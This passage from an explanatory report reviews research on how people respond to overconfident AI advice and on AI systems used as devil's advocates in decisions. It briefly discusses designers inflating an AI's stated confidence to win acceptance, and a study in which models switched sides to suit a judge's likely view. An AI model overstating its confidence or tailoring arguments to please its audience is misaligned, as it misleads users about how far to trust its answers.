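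If people adapt like this, overstatement stops doing much harm, but it also no longer makes them take more advice. A designer could then inflate the figures further, and users would have to learn to discount those too.

The learning also took place in very favourable conditions. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer could have judged 97% of them correctly. In the city experiment, most people who used an overconfident AI without feedback never noticed that it was overconfident. Everyday use is often more like the city experiment. A user who asks whether a product will be ready by 1 March may wait weeks to find out, and can't tell from one late launch whether the AI's "90%" was an exaggeration.

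*As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that people's confidence in their own judgement moves towards the confidence an AI expresses. An AI that overstates its case could therefore make people too sure of their own conclusions and less inclined to check them.

### What happens when users find out

Psychologists have studied the same problem with human witnesses and advisers. *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008) argues that people take confidence as a sign of accuracy until they have evidence of how well a source's confidence matches its record. They then judge the source by its calibration.

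A confident source can lose more credibility from a mistake than an unconfident one. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues compared confident and unconfident witnesses. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people in one experiment, about a car accident, at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, people found the unconfident witness more credible.

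People can penalise overconfidence only if they discover it. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) tested what happens when discovery is easy, costly or impossible. In the larger of its two studies, 377 people estimated strangers' weights from five photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. The adviser was either highly confident (95% on average) or not (30%), and either always right or always wrong.

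When people learned after each photograph how close the adviser had been, they rated confident but inaccurate advisers lowest, at 2.39 out of 5, compared with 2.98 for advisers who were equally inaccurate but less confident. Accurate advisers were rated well regardless of their confidence. However, confidence had no clear effect on how far people moved towards the advice, which depended mainly on whether the adviser had been accurate.

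When people got no feedback, they moved 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60% of the way towards an unconfident one's. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how far they moved.

The third condition is the most relevant to scrutiny. Before each photograph, participants could give up a lottery ticket to find out afterwards how accurate the adviser had been. On average, they did this 1.58 times out of five for unconfident advisers, but only 0.63 times for confident ones. Confident advisers were far more persuasive than unconfident ones among participants who never checked, but confidence made no difference among those who did. However, people who choose to check may be less easily impressed to begin with.

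This is evidence against the hope that a bold claim will make people check it. The evidence is limited, because the advisers were supposedly human, the gap between 30% and 95% was very wide, and participants had little reason to care about a stranger's weight. Someone who has spent months on a product might well contest a confident claim that it will be late. But when people have no strong view, an adviser's confidence seems to make them think checking is unnecessary.

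Users may also be slow to regain trust in an AI. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that as few as five answers with confidence poorly matched to their accuracy can reduce trust, especially if the AI is confidently wrong, and that the loss persists over later interactions. If the AI is miscalibrated on only one type of question, people trust it less on that type. This reaction is sensible, but it means that overstating confidence to get more users to accept an assistant's answers could reduce its influence later, even when it is right.

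In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled what happens when listeners expect exaggeration from the start. In their model of "cheap talk", an expert knows something the listener doesn't, can say anything without penalty, and wants the listener to go further in one direction than the facts warrant. A listener who knows this won't take precise claims at face value, so only vague claims are credible. The more the expert wants to exaggerate, the vaguer the credible claims become, until the expert can't convey any information at all.

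For example, suppose an assistant's estimates are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, and it aims to leave users 10 points too confident. In a standard version of the model, at most two messages remain credible, "below 30%" and "above 30%". Users take the first to mean 15% on average and the second to mean 65%. An assistant whose estimate is 29% aims for the user to believe 39%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so it has no reason to lie. If the assistant instead aims to leave users 25 points too confident, the gap between an estimate of 65% and a claim of 90%, no message is credible.

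Real users rarely reason as carefully as the model assumes, and many don't notice overconfidence. The model also assumes that the expert's interests differ from the listener's, whereas a designer might inflate an AI's confidence for the user's good. But a user who knows that the AI's stated confidence is inflated has reason to discount it, whatever the designer's motive.

Comparisons can be credible even when absolute claims aren't. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that an expert who wants to exaggerate about several things can still compare them credibly, because ranking one higher means ranking another lower. Even an assistant known for overstatement could be believed when it says that its launch forecast is less reliable than its budget forecast, which would be enough to tell the user which one to check first.

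## Does devil's advocacy work among people, and must the advocate believe the case?

An assistant that openly argues a side as a role can give its user something to argue with and still be honest about its confidence. The Catholic Church used this method for centuries, appointing an official, the "devil's advocate", to argue against each proposed saint, and companies later borrowed it for planning. Most experiments find that a devil's advocate is better than no opposition, but someone who really disagrees usually does more to make people think.

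The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic case for hearing opposing views in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular view may be right, but Mill thought people need to hear it even when it is wrong. Someone who has never had to answer objections to a true opinion holds it as "dead dogma". They can't explain why it is true, and in time they forget what it means. If they don't know the other side's reasons, they have no good ground for preferring their own view.

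Mill also wanted students to hear objections from people who believe them and defend them in earnest, because teachers who present opposing arguments together with the replies tend to make those arguments sound weak. Where no such people exist, he thought someone should supply the best arguments "the most skilful devil's advocate can conjure up". Belief matters in this argument mainly because believers make the strongest case, so Mill would have little reason to prefer a believer to an advocate who could argue just as well without believing the case.

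### Why opposition might help

One explanation is that opposition makes it easier for people to disagree with a group. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one actor answered correctly. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, told Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so even a mistaken challenger can free others to think for themselves. This probably matters less to a user alone with an assistant, who faces no majority.

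Opposition can also change which evidence people look for. A team that favours launching on 1 March tends to look for signs that the date is achievable, and an objection can prompt someone to look for signs that it isn't.

A third explanation is that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, as the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011. On their account, people are lazy and one-sided when they produce arguments but much stricter when they judge someone else's, especially if they dislike the conclusion. Mercier and colleagues later tested this by having people solve logic problems and then showing them one of their own arguments as if it came from another participant. About half didn't notice, and more than half of those rejected the argument they had made a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if its conclusion was wrong.

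So users might judge an AI's argument more critically than their own thoughts, but how critically depends partly on whether they disagree with it. In Shaw and Nave's study, a chatbot gave wrong answers that people already found tempting, and most people who consulted it accepted them.

### What the management experiments found

From the late 1960s, management researchers compared ways of building disagreement into planning. Suppose half of a team recommends launching on 1 March. Under devil's advocacy, the other half attacks the plan and its assumptions without proposing another. Under "dialectical inquiry", the other half builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions. It might assume that testing will slip again and propose a May launch. The two halves then debate until they agree. Researchers usually compared these methods with "consensus", in which a group talks until everyone can accept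 a decision, or with giving people an expert's plan.

In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan had groups of MBA students analyse a business case by one of the first three methods. Management academics then rated the results. Groups that used either conflict method produced better recommendations and underlying assumptions than consensus groups did. Members of the consensus groups, though, were more satisfied, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the decision.

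*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) found much the same among middle managers who did strategic planning. Managers in the conflict groups also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time and their members reacted better to the process. A related analysis, *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989), found that groups using either conflict method did better than the average of their members working individually, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that the consensus groups agreed too easily to use everything their members knew.

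Researchers disagree about whether a critique (devil's advocacy) or a full rival plan (dialectical inquiry) works better. Dialectical inquiry brought out better assumptions in the 1986 experiment, but the 1989 experiment with managers found no difference. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. Charles Schwenk concluded in a 1990 meta-analysis of the experiments that neither method was better overall. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations support dialectical inquiry. The experiments deserve more weight on this question, because a company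 that tries one method on one decision can't know how it would have done with the other.

Much of this research is about groups, but some early experiments put people in a position like that of a user reading an AI's objections alone. In 1980 Richard Cosier and Schwenk asked 96 business students to predict companies' price/earnings ratios from three financial measures. Some received only an expert's plan for making the predictions, while others also received either a critique of it or a rival plan. Cosier and Schwenk concluded that a rival plan leads people to pick one of the two, whereas a critique encourages them to test the plan's assumptions against the data. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise Schwenk's meta-analysis as finding that individuals who encountered a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who did not.

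Other management researchers objected that handing students two documents is nothing like a real debate. That objection is fair if the research is used to advise company boards. It is less of a problem for AI assistants, because a user who asks one for the case against 1 March also receives text and decides alone what to do with it.

The Schweiger results also call for caution because they rely on judges' ratings, since a business case has no known correct answer. The conflict methods also give groups a procedure to follow, and Fjermestad notes that groups with a specific procedure often do better than groups that simply try to agree. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the procedure rather than the disagreement.

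Conflict can also strain relationships. *Uncovering hidden profiles* studied teams in which each member held only part of the information needed to find the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that talked freely, but had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. De Dreu and Weingart report that the benefit of disagreement fades quickly as conflict intensifies. In their own meta-analysis, teams that argued more about their work tended to perform worse, although struggling teams may have more to argue about.

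At least one experiment found no such loss of goodwill. In *The Boundaries Extended*, Chanin and Simko (1991) had 24 groups of students or managers run a simulated company. Groups using either conflict method were more satisfied with the process than consensus groups. The evidence is weak because some treatments had only two groups of managers. But people may mind an argument less when it is part of a game, and arguing with an AI may feel more like a game than arguing with a colleague.

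### Considering the opposite without an advocate

People can also argue against themselves. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston recruited students with strong views for or against the death penalty and showed them two studies, one suggesting it deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. People typically find the study that agrees with them more convincing and become surer of their view. Telling students to be as objective and unbiased as possible did little to change this.

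Another group had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if the same methods had produced the opposite result. This instruction corrected much of the bias. A second experiment, on how people test a first impression of someone's personality, also found that considering the opposite worked better than trying to be fair. It helped both when people were explicitly told to do it and when they just saw materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

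Presumably the students who tried to be fair thought they already were, whereas considering the opposite gave students something specific to do. Nemeth described a more demanding version to Schlitz. At the investment firm Finchwood Capital, staff who have decided to buy a stock must then spend several days writing a case against buying it and answer questions about that case. Nemeth, who is usually sceptical of role-play, thinks this is about as close as a group can get to authentic dissent when no one in it actually disagrees.

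It differs from ordinary devil's advocacy in that the people who made the decision have to build the case against it. An assistant can write a good case against a launch date in seconds, but the user hasn't had to work out what might go wrong. They may learn new facts from the assistant's case and still do less thinking than Finchwood's staff.

### Does it matter whether the advocate means it?

Nemeth's experiments suggest that listeners' beliefs about an advocate's sincerity matter even when the arguments are the same. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of them. Participants considered a legal case about compensation, and each learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some groups, a fourth person, B, also agreed. In other groups, B argued for a high award, and participants learned either that this was B's true opinion or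 that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written B's arguments in advance, so they were identical either way. Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that the devil's advocate in this earlier experiment mainly led people to think of further support for their original view. Authentic dissent has tended to make people think more widely. A user who reads "Let me argue the other side" from an assistant may likewise put their effort into defending 1 March and end up more attached to it.

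B's arguments were preprogrammed, so nobody in the experiment held B's opinion. The experiment therefore tested what happens when listeners think a dissenter is sincere, and it can't show that the dissenter must be sincere. An AI might provide the same benefit if users didn't know it was playing devil's advocate, which makes unlabelled devil's advocacy tempting as well as ethically doubtful.

In the earlier experiment, participants didn't know what the devil's advocate really thought, and the role might have worked better if they had. So Nemeth and colleagues compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate. The table adapts their conditions to an assistant that opposes a 1 March launch.

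| Condition | What listeners know | How an assistant might put it |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic dissent | The speaker disagrees and has no assigned role | "I don't think it will be ready. Testing has slipped twice." |
| Role matches belief | The speaker has a role and agrees with the assigned side | "You asked for the case against, and I do think it will be late. Testing has slipped twice." |
| Role contradicts belief | The speaker has a role and disagrees with the assigned side | "I think it will be ready, but here is the case against. Testing has slipped twice." |
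| Role, belief unknown | The speaker has a role and may believe either side | "Let me argue the other side, whatever my own view. Testing has slipped twice." |

This time the researchers measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. Authentic dissent did better than all three kinds of devil's advocacy. This is surprising for the advocate who believed the assigned position, because listeners knew that this person meant what they said. It seems that belief isn't enough once someone has been assigned the role. Perhaps listeners attribute the objection to the assignment and feel less need to answer it. Nemeth told Schlitz that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, but that doesn't explain why an advocate who wasn't pretending also did worse.

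These results fit with the management experiments better than they first seem to, because the two sets of studies made different comparisons. Nemeth and colleagues mainly compared a devil's advocate with a real dissenter, whereas the management researchers compared a devil's advocate with agreement or an unchallenged plan. A devil's advocate can be worse than a real dissenter and still be better than no challenge. The studies also measured different outcomes, and having many original thoughts doesn't guarantee a good decision. Still, Nemeth's stronger claim to Schlitz, that devil's advocates don't make people think about the alternative at all, is hard to reconcile with the conflict groups' better plans.

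*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found that real disagreement also did more than devil's advocacy to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. The experiment placed 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups all three members favoured the same option at the start, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each kind also used devil's advocacy. Confidence explained an important part of the effect on what groups looked for, which fits Sah and colleagues' finding that people check confident advisers less.

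Sincerity may not be the whole reason, because a member who really prefers another option can also ask for information about it and help decide what the group reads. The group's search would then become more balanced even if the dissenter persuaded nobody. Nemeth's preprogrammed experiment avoids this confound by keeping the arguments the same, but it measured people's thoughts rather than their searches. A single user has no dissenting colleague, so an assistant would have to persuade them to look at the other side's evidence.

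Appointing a devil's advocate may still help where there is already some real disagreement. Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds, to see whether they kept putting money into a losing choice. Groups did this less when their members had disagreed at the start and they also appointed a devil's advocate. Perhaps the role makes a doubter feel free to keep objecting after the others want to move on.

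### AI debaters that argue for what they believe

Nemeth kept the arguments constant and varied what listeners thought of the speaker. Mill worried that people who don't believe a case will argue it badly. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested something close to Mill's concern with four AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. All four are now well behind the best models.

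Carro and colleagues started with 300 moral dilemmas and other contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked each model every question five times and took its most frequent answer as its belief. Then they reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed sides, which left 145. This shows that a model favours an answer fairly consistently, but it is weak evidence of anything like human conviction. The researchers themselves call their measure of belief relatively weak.

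The models then debated each other in three rounds, sometimes for the side they favoured and sometimes against it. Another AI, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every debate. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the side they favoured. The same was true when one model argued alone and answered the judge's questions.

This seems to support Mill, but the judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions. When the debaters spoke simultaneously, it chose the same side of a question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models argued or how. If most models think a person should keep a promise in some dilemma, a debater on that side believes its own case and also argues before a judge that already agrees. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. A better test would use questions on which the debater and the judge disagree,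 or human judges whose views the researchers had measured first.

A second comparison points the other way. The researchers gave another AI, GPT-5-chat, pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the side that model favoured and one against it, without saying which was which. For all four models, GPT-5-chat rated the arguments against the model's own belief as clearer and more relevant. These arguments also tended to contain more evidence and to attack the opponent more.

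Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's own belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in humans, but they aren't sure the comparison applies to AI. Whatever the reason, the result is encouraging for devil's advocacy. An advocate can inform the user without winning the argument. If an assistant thinks a product will be ready, a clear, well-evidenced case that it won't be is useful even if the user remains unconvinced. However, we can't tell from GPT-5-chat's ratings whether such a case would help a person notice a mistake.

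The study also suggests that designers shouldn't leave the choice of side to the AI. The researchers described a judge whose character conflicted with a model's belief, then asked the model to choose a side to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge was likely to favor. Without a description of the judge, they rarely switched. An assistant that picks its own side might therefore agree with the user when the user needs an opponent.

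### What could be different for an AI

A person who keeps objecting can lose friends or a promotion. Even people who only play devil's advocate may worry about how others see them, which *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives as a reason for building an AI to do it. An AI has no standing in the group to lose, so it can raise the same objection in every meeting, and nobody has to wonder whether it is objecting to advance its own career. It should also be easy to tell it to stop if the argument becomes unpleasant.

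But human dissent is convincing partly because it is risky. If a junior engineer tells the whole company that the product won't be ready, colleagues may assume the engineer has a good reason for taking that risk. An AI takes no such risk, and most users know that it could argue the opposite if they asked. Even a sincere objection from an AI may therefore sound like role-play.

Chiang and colleagues hoped that language models could present "genuine opposing viewpoints". A model told to disagree doesn't do that in Nemeth's sense, however fluent it is. Its own estimate may favour the side it is arguing against, or it may have no stable estimate, but it can tell the user which is true. An assistant comes closest to authentic dissent when it gives its actual estimate and its reasons, as in "I'd put readiness at 35%, and here is why". Users can't see whether the assistant is convinced, but they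 can compare its past estimates with what happened, and a good record might give them a reason to take its objection seriously.

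## Does an AI devil's advocate improve decisions?

An AI devil's advocate sometimes improves decisions, depending heavily on what it argues against. In the one experiment that compared targets, groups decided slightly better when a language model argued against another AI's advice, but no better when it argued against the group's own majority. Arguing against a single user's answer corrects some mistakes but also leads people to abandon right answers. There is less evidence than the number of studies suggests, because several measured how people felt about a discussion, or how much they changed their work, without checking whether they ended up right.

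### Attacking the AI's advice or the group's majority

Chiang and colleagues tested their advocate in 2024 on groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each participant read a real defendant's profile, made a prediction alone, and then saw a statistical risk model's prediction. The group discussed the case in a text chat, everyone predicted again, and the majority's prediction became the group's decision. In all, 350 people completed the experiment in 120 groups, most with three members.

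The researchers deliberately gave the groups a biased model, trained on data that left out Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. As a result, its predictions were correct for 66% of defendants overall but only 48% of those in the missing subgroup. Participants first practised on eight cases and learned the outcome of each, but none came from the subgroup, so they had no way to discover the weakness. On the eight cases that each group then discussed, the model was right 4.5 times on average, slightly more than the 4 expected from random guessing.

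Most groups also had a labelled devil's advocate in the chat, which ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated model. It argued against either the risk model's prediction or the prediction that most members had initially made. The simpler version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that. The interactive version checked each new message for an argument supporting the prediction it opposed and, if it found one, challenged the reasoning in a sentence or two. The table compares each version with 24 groups that had no advocate.

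| Target | Interactive advocate | Opening criticisms only |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model's prediction | Accuracy up by 0.135 standard deviations, p = 0.047 (28 groups) | No significant change in accuracy; perhaps more use of right advice, p = 0.062 (28 groups) |
| The majority's first prediction | No significant change (17 groups) | No significant change (23 groups) |

For a yes-or-no decision, an effect of 0.135 standard deviations is about 7 percentage points at most, or roughly one more right decision in 15. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers also compared four advocates on several outcomes, and one borderline result among that many comparisons could well be due to chance.

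Chiang and colleagues describe the gain as more appropriate reliance on AI, but no version of the advocate significantly reduced how often groups followed the model when it was wrong. Most of the improvement came on ordinary cases rather than in the subgroup where the model was weakest. The advocate had little basis for challenging the model in that subgroup, because it received the model's prediction but no information about the gap in the model's training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this information might have helped.

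The researchers offer two explanations for why attacking the majority didn't work. The advocate's arguments may have been too weak to move people who already agreed with each other, or the criticism may have hurt members' confidence and made them less willing to talk. The task may also have contributed. When most members agreed with the risk model, both kinds of advocate argued the same side. They differed only when the majority disagreed with the model, and then an advocate that attacked the majority was defending a model that was wrong almost half the time.

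Groups with an interactive devil's advocate that argued against the model wrote about 200 more words than groups with no advocate. They had the highest accuracy of all the groups but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in groups whose advocate only made opening criticisms of the model. They also found their teammates' information less useful than groups with no advocate did (3.82 versus 4.41). Chiang and colleagues suspect that the constant argument caused some discomfort. Choosing between the two advocate designs by users' ratings of their own performance would have favored the less accurate one.

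The advocate caused some of the irritation by repeating itself and asking about facts that weren't in the profiles. One participant eventually suggested they "let the devil dance by its own". A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

### Attacking the user's own answer

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, asked 140 people to sort 20 short news items into business, entertainment or politics. People chose a category, received help from an AI and chose again. Without help, people were right about 80% of the time. The AI was right on either 90% or 65% of the items, and participants knew which. It played one of three roles:

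- The recommender named a category and highlighted the words for and against it.
- The analyser showed the evidence for and against every category and marked two as plausible, without recommending either.
- The devil's advocate highlighted only the words that counted against the user's choice, and pointed to an alternative. It did this even when the AI agreed with the user.

When the AI was right 90% of the time, the recommender led to the most accurate final answers. This is unsurprising, since the other two roles didn't show people an answer that was usually right. When the AI was right only 65% of the time, its recommendations were worse than people's own judgement. The analyser then led to the most accurate answers, though its lead was statistically clear only over the devil's advocate. With the analyser, people could use the AI's evidence without having to resist a wrong recommendation.

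The devil's advocate never ranked first. It tended to reduce overreliance and increase underreliance whichever AI people had, and people were reluctant to keep using it. Much of the problem is that people have more right answers to lose than wrong ones to fix, as when they are indiscriminately suspicious of a mostly reliable AI. If the devil's advocate persuades someone who is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions to drop 10% of the right answers, they have to drop 40% of the wrong ones to get as many right as before. With three categories, they would have to drop even more, because they may replace one wrong answer with another.

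The figures for overreliance need some caution. The better AI's overreliance rate is based on only two news stories, because it was wrong on just two of the 20. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer on those stories as overreliance, although people with the devil's advocate never saw which category the AI favoured. This devil's advocate only highlighted words, and one that could explain its objections might be more persuasive, whether those objections were right or wrong.

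Language models can be persuasive devil's advocates. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against older people's answers to two moral dilemmas. About 32% reversed their judgement on whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and 37% on whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop it. The experiment didn't test human counterarguments, so it can't show that the AI was unusually convincing. The reversals also don't show that people's judgement improved, because an AI that opposes whatever a person says will push people with opposite views in opposite directions, and those changes can't all be improvements.

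### Speaking up for a minority

An advocate might also help someone who already disagrees with the group but is afraid to say so. *Voice for the Voiceless* describes an experiment in which 96 people in South Korea formed 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors believed they would decide part of the junior's pay. In decisions such as whom to promote, background information led the seniors to prefer a safe option and the junior an ambitious one.

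Every group did one task without AI and another with an advocate that ran on GPT-4o. In half the groups, the advocate posted its own counterargument after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send the advocate private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. The table shows how juniors rated the discussions from 1 to 7. "Psychological safety" means how safe people felt speaking up.

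| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI makes its own counterarguments | AI relays the junior's views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Influence on the decision | 3.54 | 4.08 | 2.42 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome | 3.83 | 5.08 | 3.25 |

The anonymous channel made things worse, although the researchers had expected it to make juniors feel safer. Juniors who could use it typed more, an average of 709 characters against 578 without AI, but the increase wasn't statistically significant and their share of the conversation didn't grow. They also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait for its turn, and by then the group had often moved on. Then they watched the seniors dismiss their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Because the arguments came from the juniors, ignoring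 them could hurt someone's feelings, which ignoring an AI's own argument would not.

One junior felt less conspicuous because the AI was dissenting too, and another said the AI's own objections made the atmosphere more fluid. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar benefits in 12 groups, where both juniors and seniors were more satisfied with the process and the outcome. Several of the figures match exactly, so these are probably 12 of the same 24 groups and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

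Juniors felt better about the discussion but didn't have much power over it. The seniors' safe option won in 19 of 24 groups on one task and 20 of 24 on the other. The tasks had no right answer, so we can't judge from the experiment whether any group decided well. One junior wondered whether the AI was worth the effort if the outcome would be the same.

### The AI as provocateur

Sarkar would give the advocate a much broader role. An AI "provocateur" would criticise people's work instead of doing it. It would raise questions about an argument's weak points and assumptions, and about whether the task is worth doing at all. Sarkar wants to build this into ordinary software instead of relying on a chat window. For example, a word processor could map the claims in a document, and a spreadsheet could prompt users to state the assumptions behind a projection.

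The proposal draws on education research in which software that regularly asked pupils critical questions produced lasting gains in reading comprehension. Sarkar acknowledges that office workers have different needs and that nobody yet knows what kind of provocations to show them, or how many.

*It makes you think* (Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) tested written provocations with 24 people, using the spreadsheet tool that suggests criteria for a shortlist. Participants chose either charities for a grant or films for a family evening, and half of them saw a short criticism beside each suggested criterion. One participant who saw a provocation about box-office takings concluded that takings measure a film's popularity more than its quality. Another thought of a factor the list had missed and added it.

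These are believable examples of critical thinking, but the evidence is qualitative. The researchers picked out remarks that people made while working, and reported only the kinds of effect that appeared in the group with provocations and not in the group without. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly in how varied their shortlists were, how much they reflected or how often they changed something (155 actions with provocations, 152 without). Drosos and colleagues reasonably attribute this to the small sample and crude measures, but the size of any benefit remains unknown.

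Two of the significant differences on individual questions count against the proposal. People who saw provocations were less likely to say they had considered that the AI's suggestion could be wrong (an average of 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.1). They also rated the system higher for providing "security". The researchers asked so many questions that these differences may be due to chance. But perhaps a suggestion that comes with its own criticism looks as though someone has already checked it. Participants also compared some provocations to the cookie notices that people click away without reading.

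An advocate that responds to a person's own draft may have more effect. In *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration among Novice Interaction Designers*, Han and Martelaro (2026) asked 45 design students to redesign a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group only reflected on it. A second read written instructions for thinking through conflicts between the people affected. A third received two rounds of objections from an AI, each in the name of someone with a stake in the site, and could steer the second round.

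Students in both the second and third groups reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements to their proposals, than those who simply reflected. A page of instructions therefore seems to provide much of the benefit. But students who faced the AI generated and discarded more ideas than those with the instructions. Han and Martelaro measured edits and students' own ratings, so we don't know whether the city's residents would have preferred the results.

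We should learn more about tone from a larger trial. In *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, Just (2025) registered a plan to collect about 950 evaluations of ideas, most of them from people who work in the relevant field. Participants would discuss an idea with a supportive, critical, balanced or ordinary chatbot, and many would rate the idea before and after. The trial would measure whether people change their minds, how confident they are, and the quality of their assessments. Data collection was due to end in November 2025, but the registry entry lists no results.

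### When members know different things

The biggest improvement in accuracy comes from a system in which devil's advocacy was only one part. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three to choose the best of three job candidates. All three members could see four facts about each candidate, and each member had two more that the others couldn't see. The best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, but each member's own facts pointed to a different person. A group could be sure of the right answer only if its members told each other what they knew.

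In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 monitored the chat without access to any of the ratings. After each new message, it scored the usefulness of three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message for groups that were agreeing too quickly. It posted the highest-scoring one only if the score was above 70. In some groups everyone saw these messages, while in others each member received private ones. With each version, all three members chose the best candidate in 26 of 46 groups (56.5%), compared with 15 of 46 groups without the AI (32.6%).

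Most participants saw a devil's advocate message, but they also received summaries and nudges, so the advocate's separate effect is unknown. A group was counted as wrong even if two of its three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to vote unanimously. Some of the gain may therefore come from more agreement rather than better judgement. Judgement may also have improved, since groups that saw the AI's messages together revealed an average of 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, against 1.7 in groups without the AI.

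Here the advocate challenged an emerging majority, which made no difference in the reoffending experiment. The two results are compatible because everyone in the reoffending experiment had read the same profile, so an objection could only make people weigh the same facts again. In the hiring task, asking "have you considered candidate B?" could prompt someone to mention a fact that the others had never seen.

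### What should the advocate attack?

An advocate helps most when it attacks something that is likely to be wrong. Suppose a share *p* of the answers it attacks are right, and people would have kept all the attacked answers if it had said nothing. If its arguments lead people to drop a fraction *a* of the right answers and *b* of the wrong ones, accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by (1 − *p*)*b* − *pa*. The advocate improves accuracy only if *b*/*a* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*).

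The table gives this break-even ratio for several targets. The last two rows use the earlier example of an assistant that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and hedges 30 answers, half of which are wrong.

| What the advocate attacks | Share already right | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The risk model's predictions in Chiang and colleagues | 56% | 1.3 |
| Users' first answers in Ma and colleagues, treated as yes-or-no | 80% | 4 |
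| The better AI's answers in Ma and colleagues, treated the same way | 90% | 9 |
| An assistant's hedged answers | 50% | 1 |
| The same assistant's unhedged answers | 93% | 13 |

If the advocate's arguments are equally persuasive against right and wrong answers, the ratio is 1. Such an advocate would have no net effect on the hedged answers and would do net harm everywhere else in the table.

So arguing against the AI's advice is useful when the AI is unsure of it, but usually unhelpful when the AI is confident and well calibrated. An assistant could recommend an answer and argue against it only when its confidence is low. Ma and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI with low confidence should switch from recommending to analysing. The main risk is that people won't take an AI seriously when it argues against its own advice. The advocate in the reoffending experiment argued against a separate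 model, whereas the spreadsheet tool criticised its own suggestions and may have made people more comfortable with them.

A majority view is worth challenging when it forms quickly and the group's members probably know different things. If one member already disagrees but has less power than the others, the AI should raise its own objections rather than pass on that person's. This way it can support the dissenter without risking that the group ignores their opinion.

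A devil's advocate is riskiest when it attacks users' own answers, because people are often right about things they know well. Attacking a draft is less risky, since its author can fix a weakness and keep the rest. Attacking an answer can still make sense when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. If a company would lose a major customer by promising 1 March and missing it, but would lose little by promising April and finishing early, its manager might want an advocate to attack every confident "yes" to the March date, even if that causes some unnecessary delays.

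## Do people reconsider when an AI disagrees, or dismiss it?

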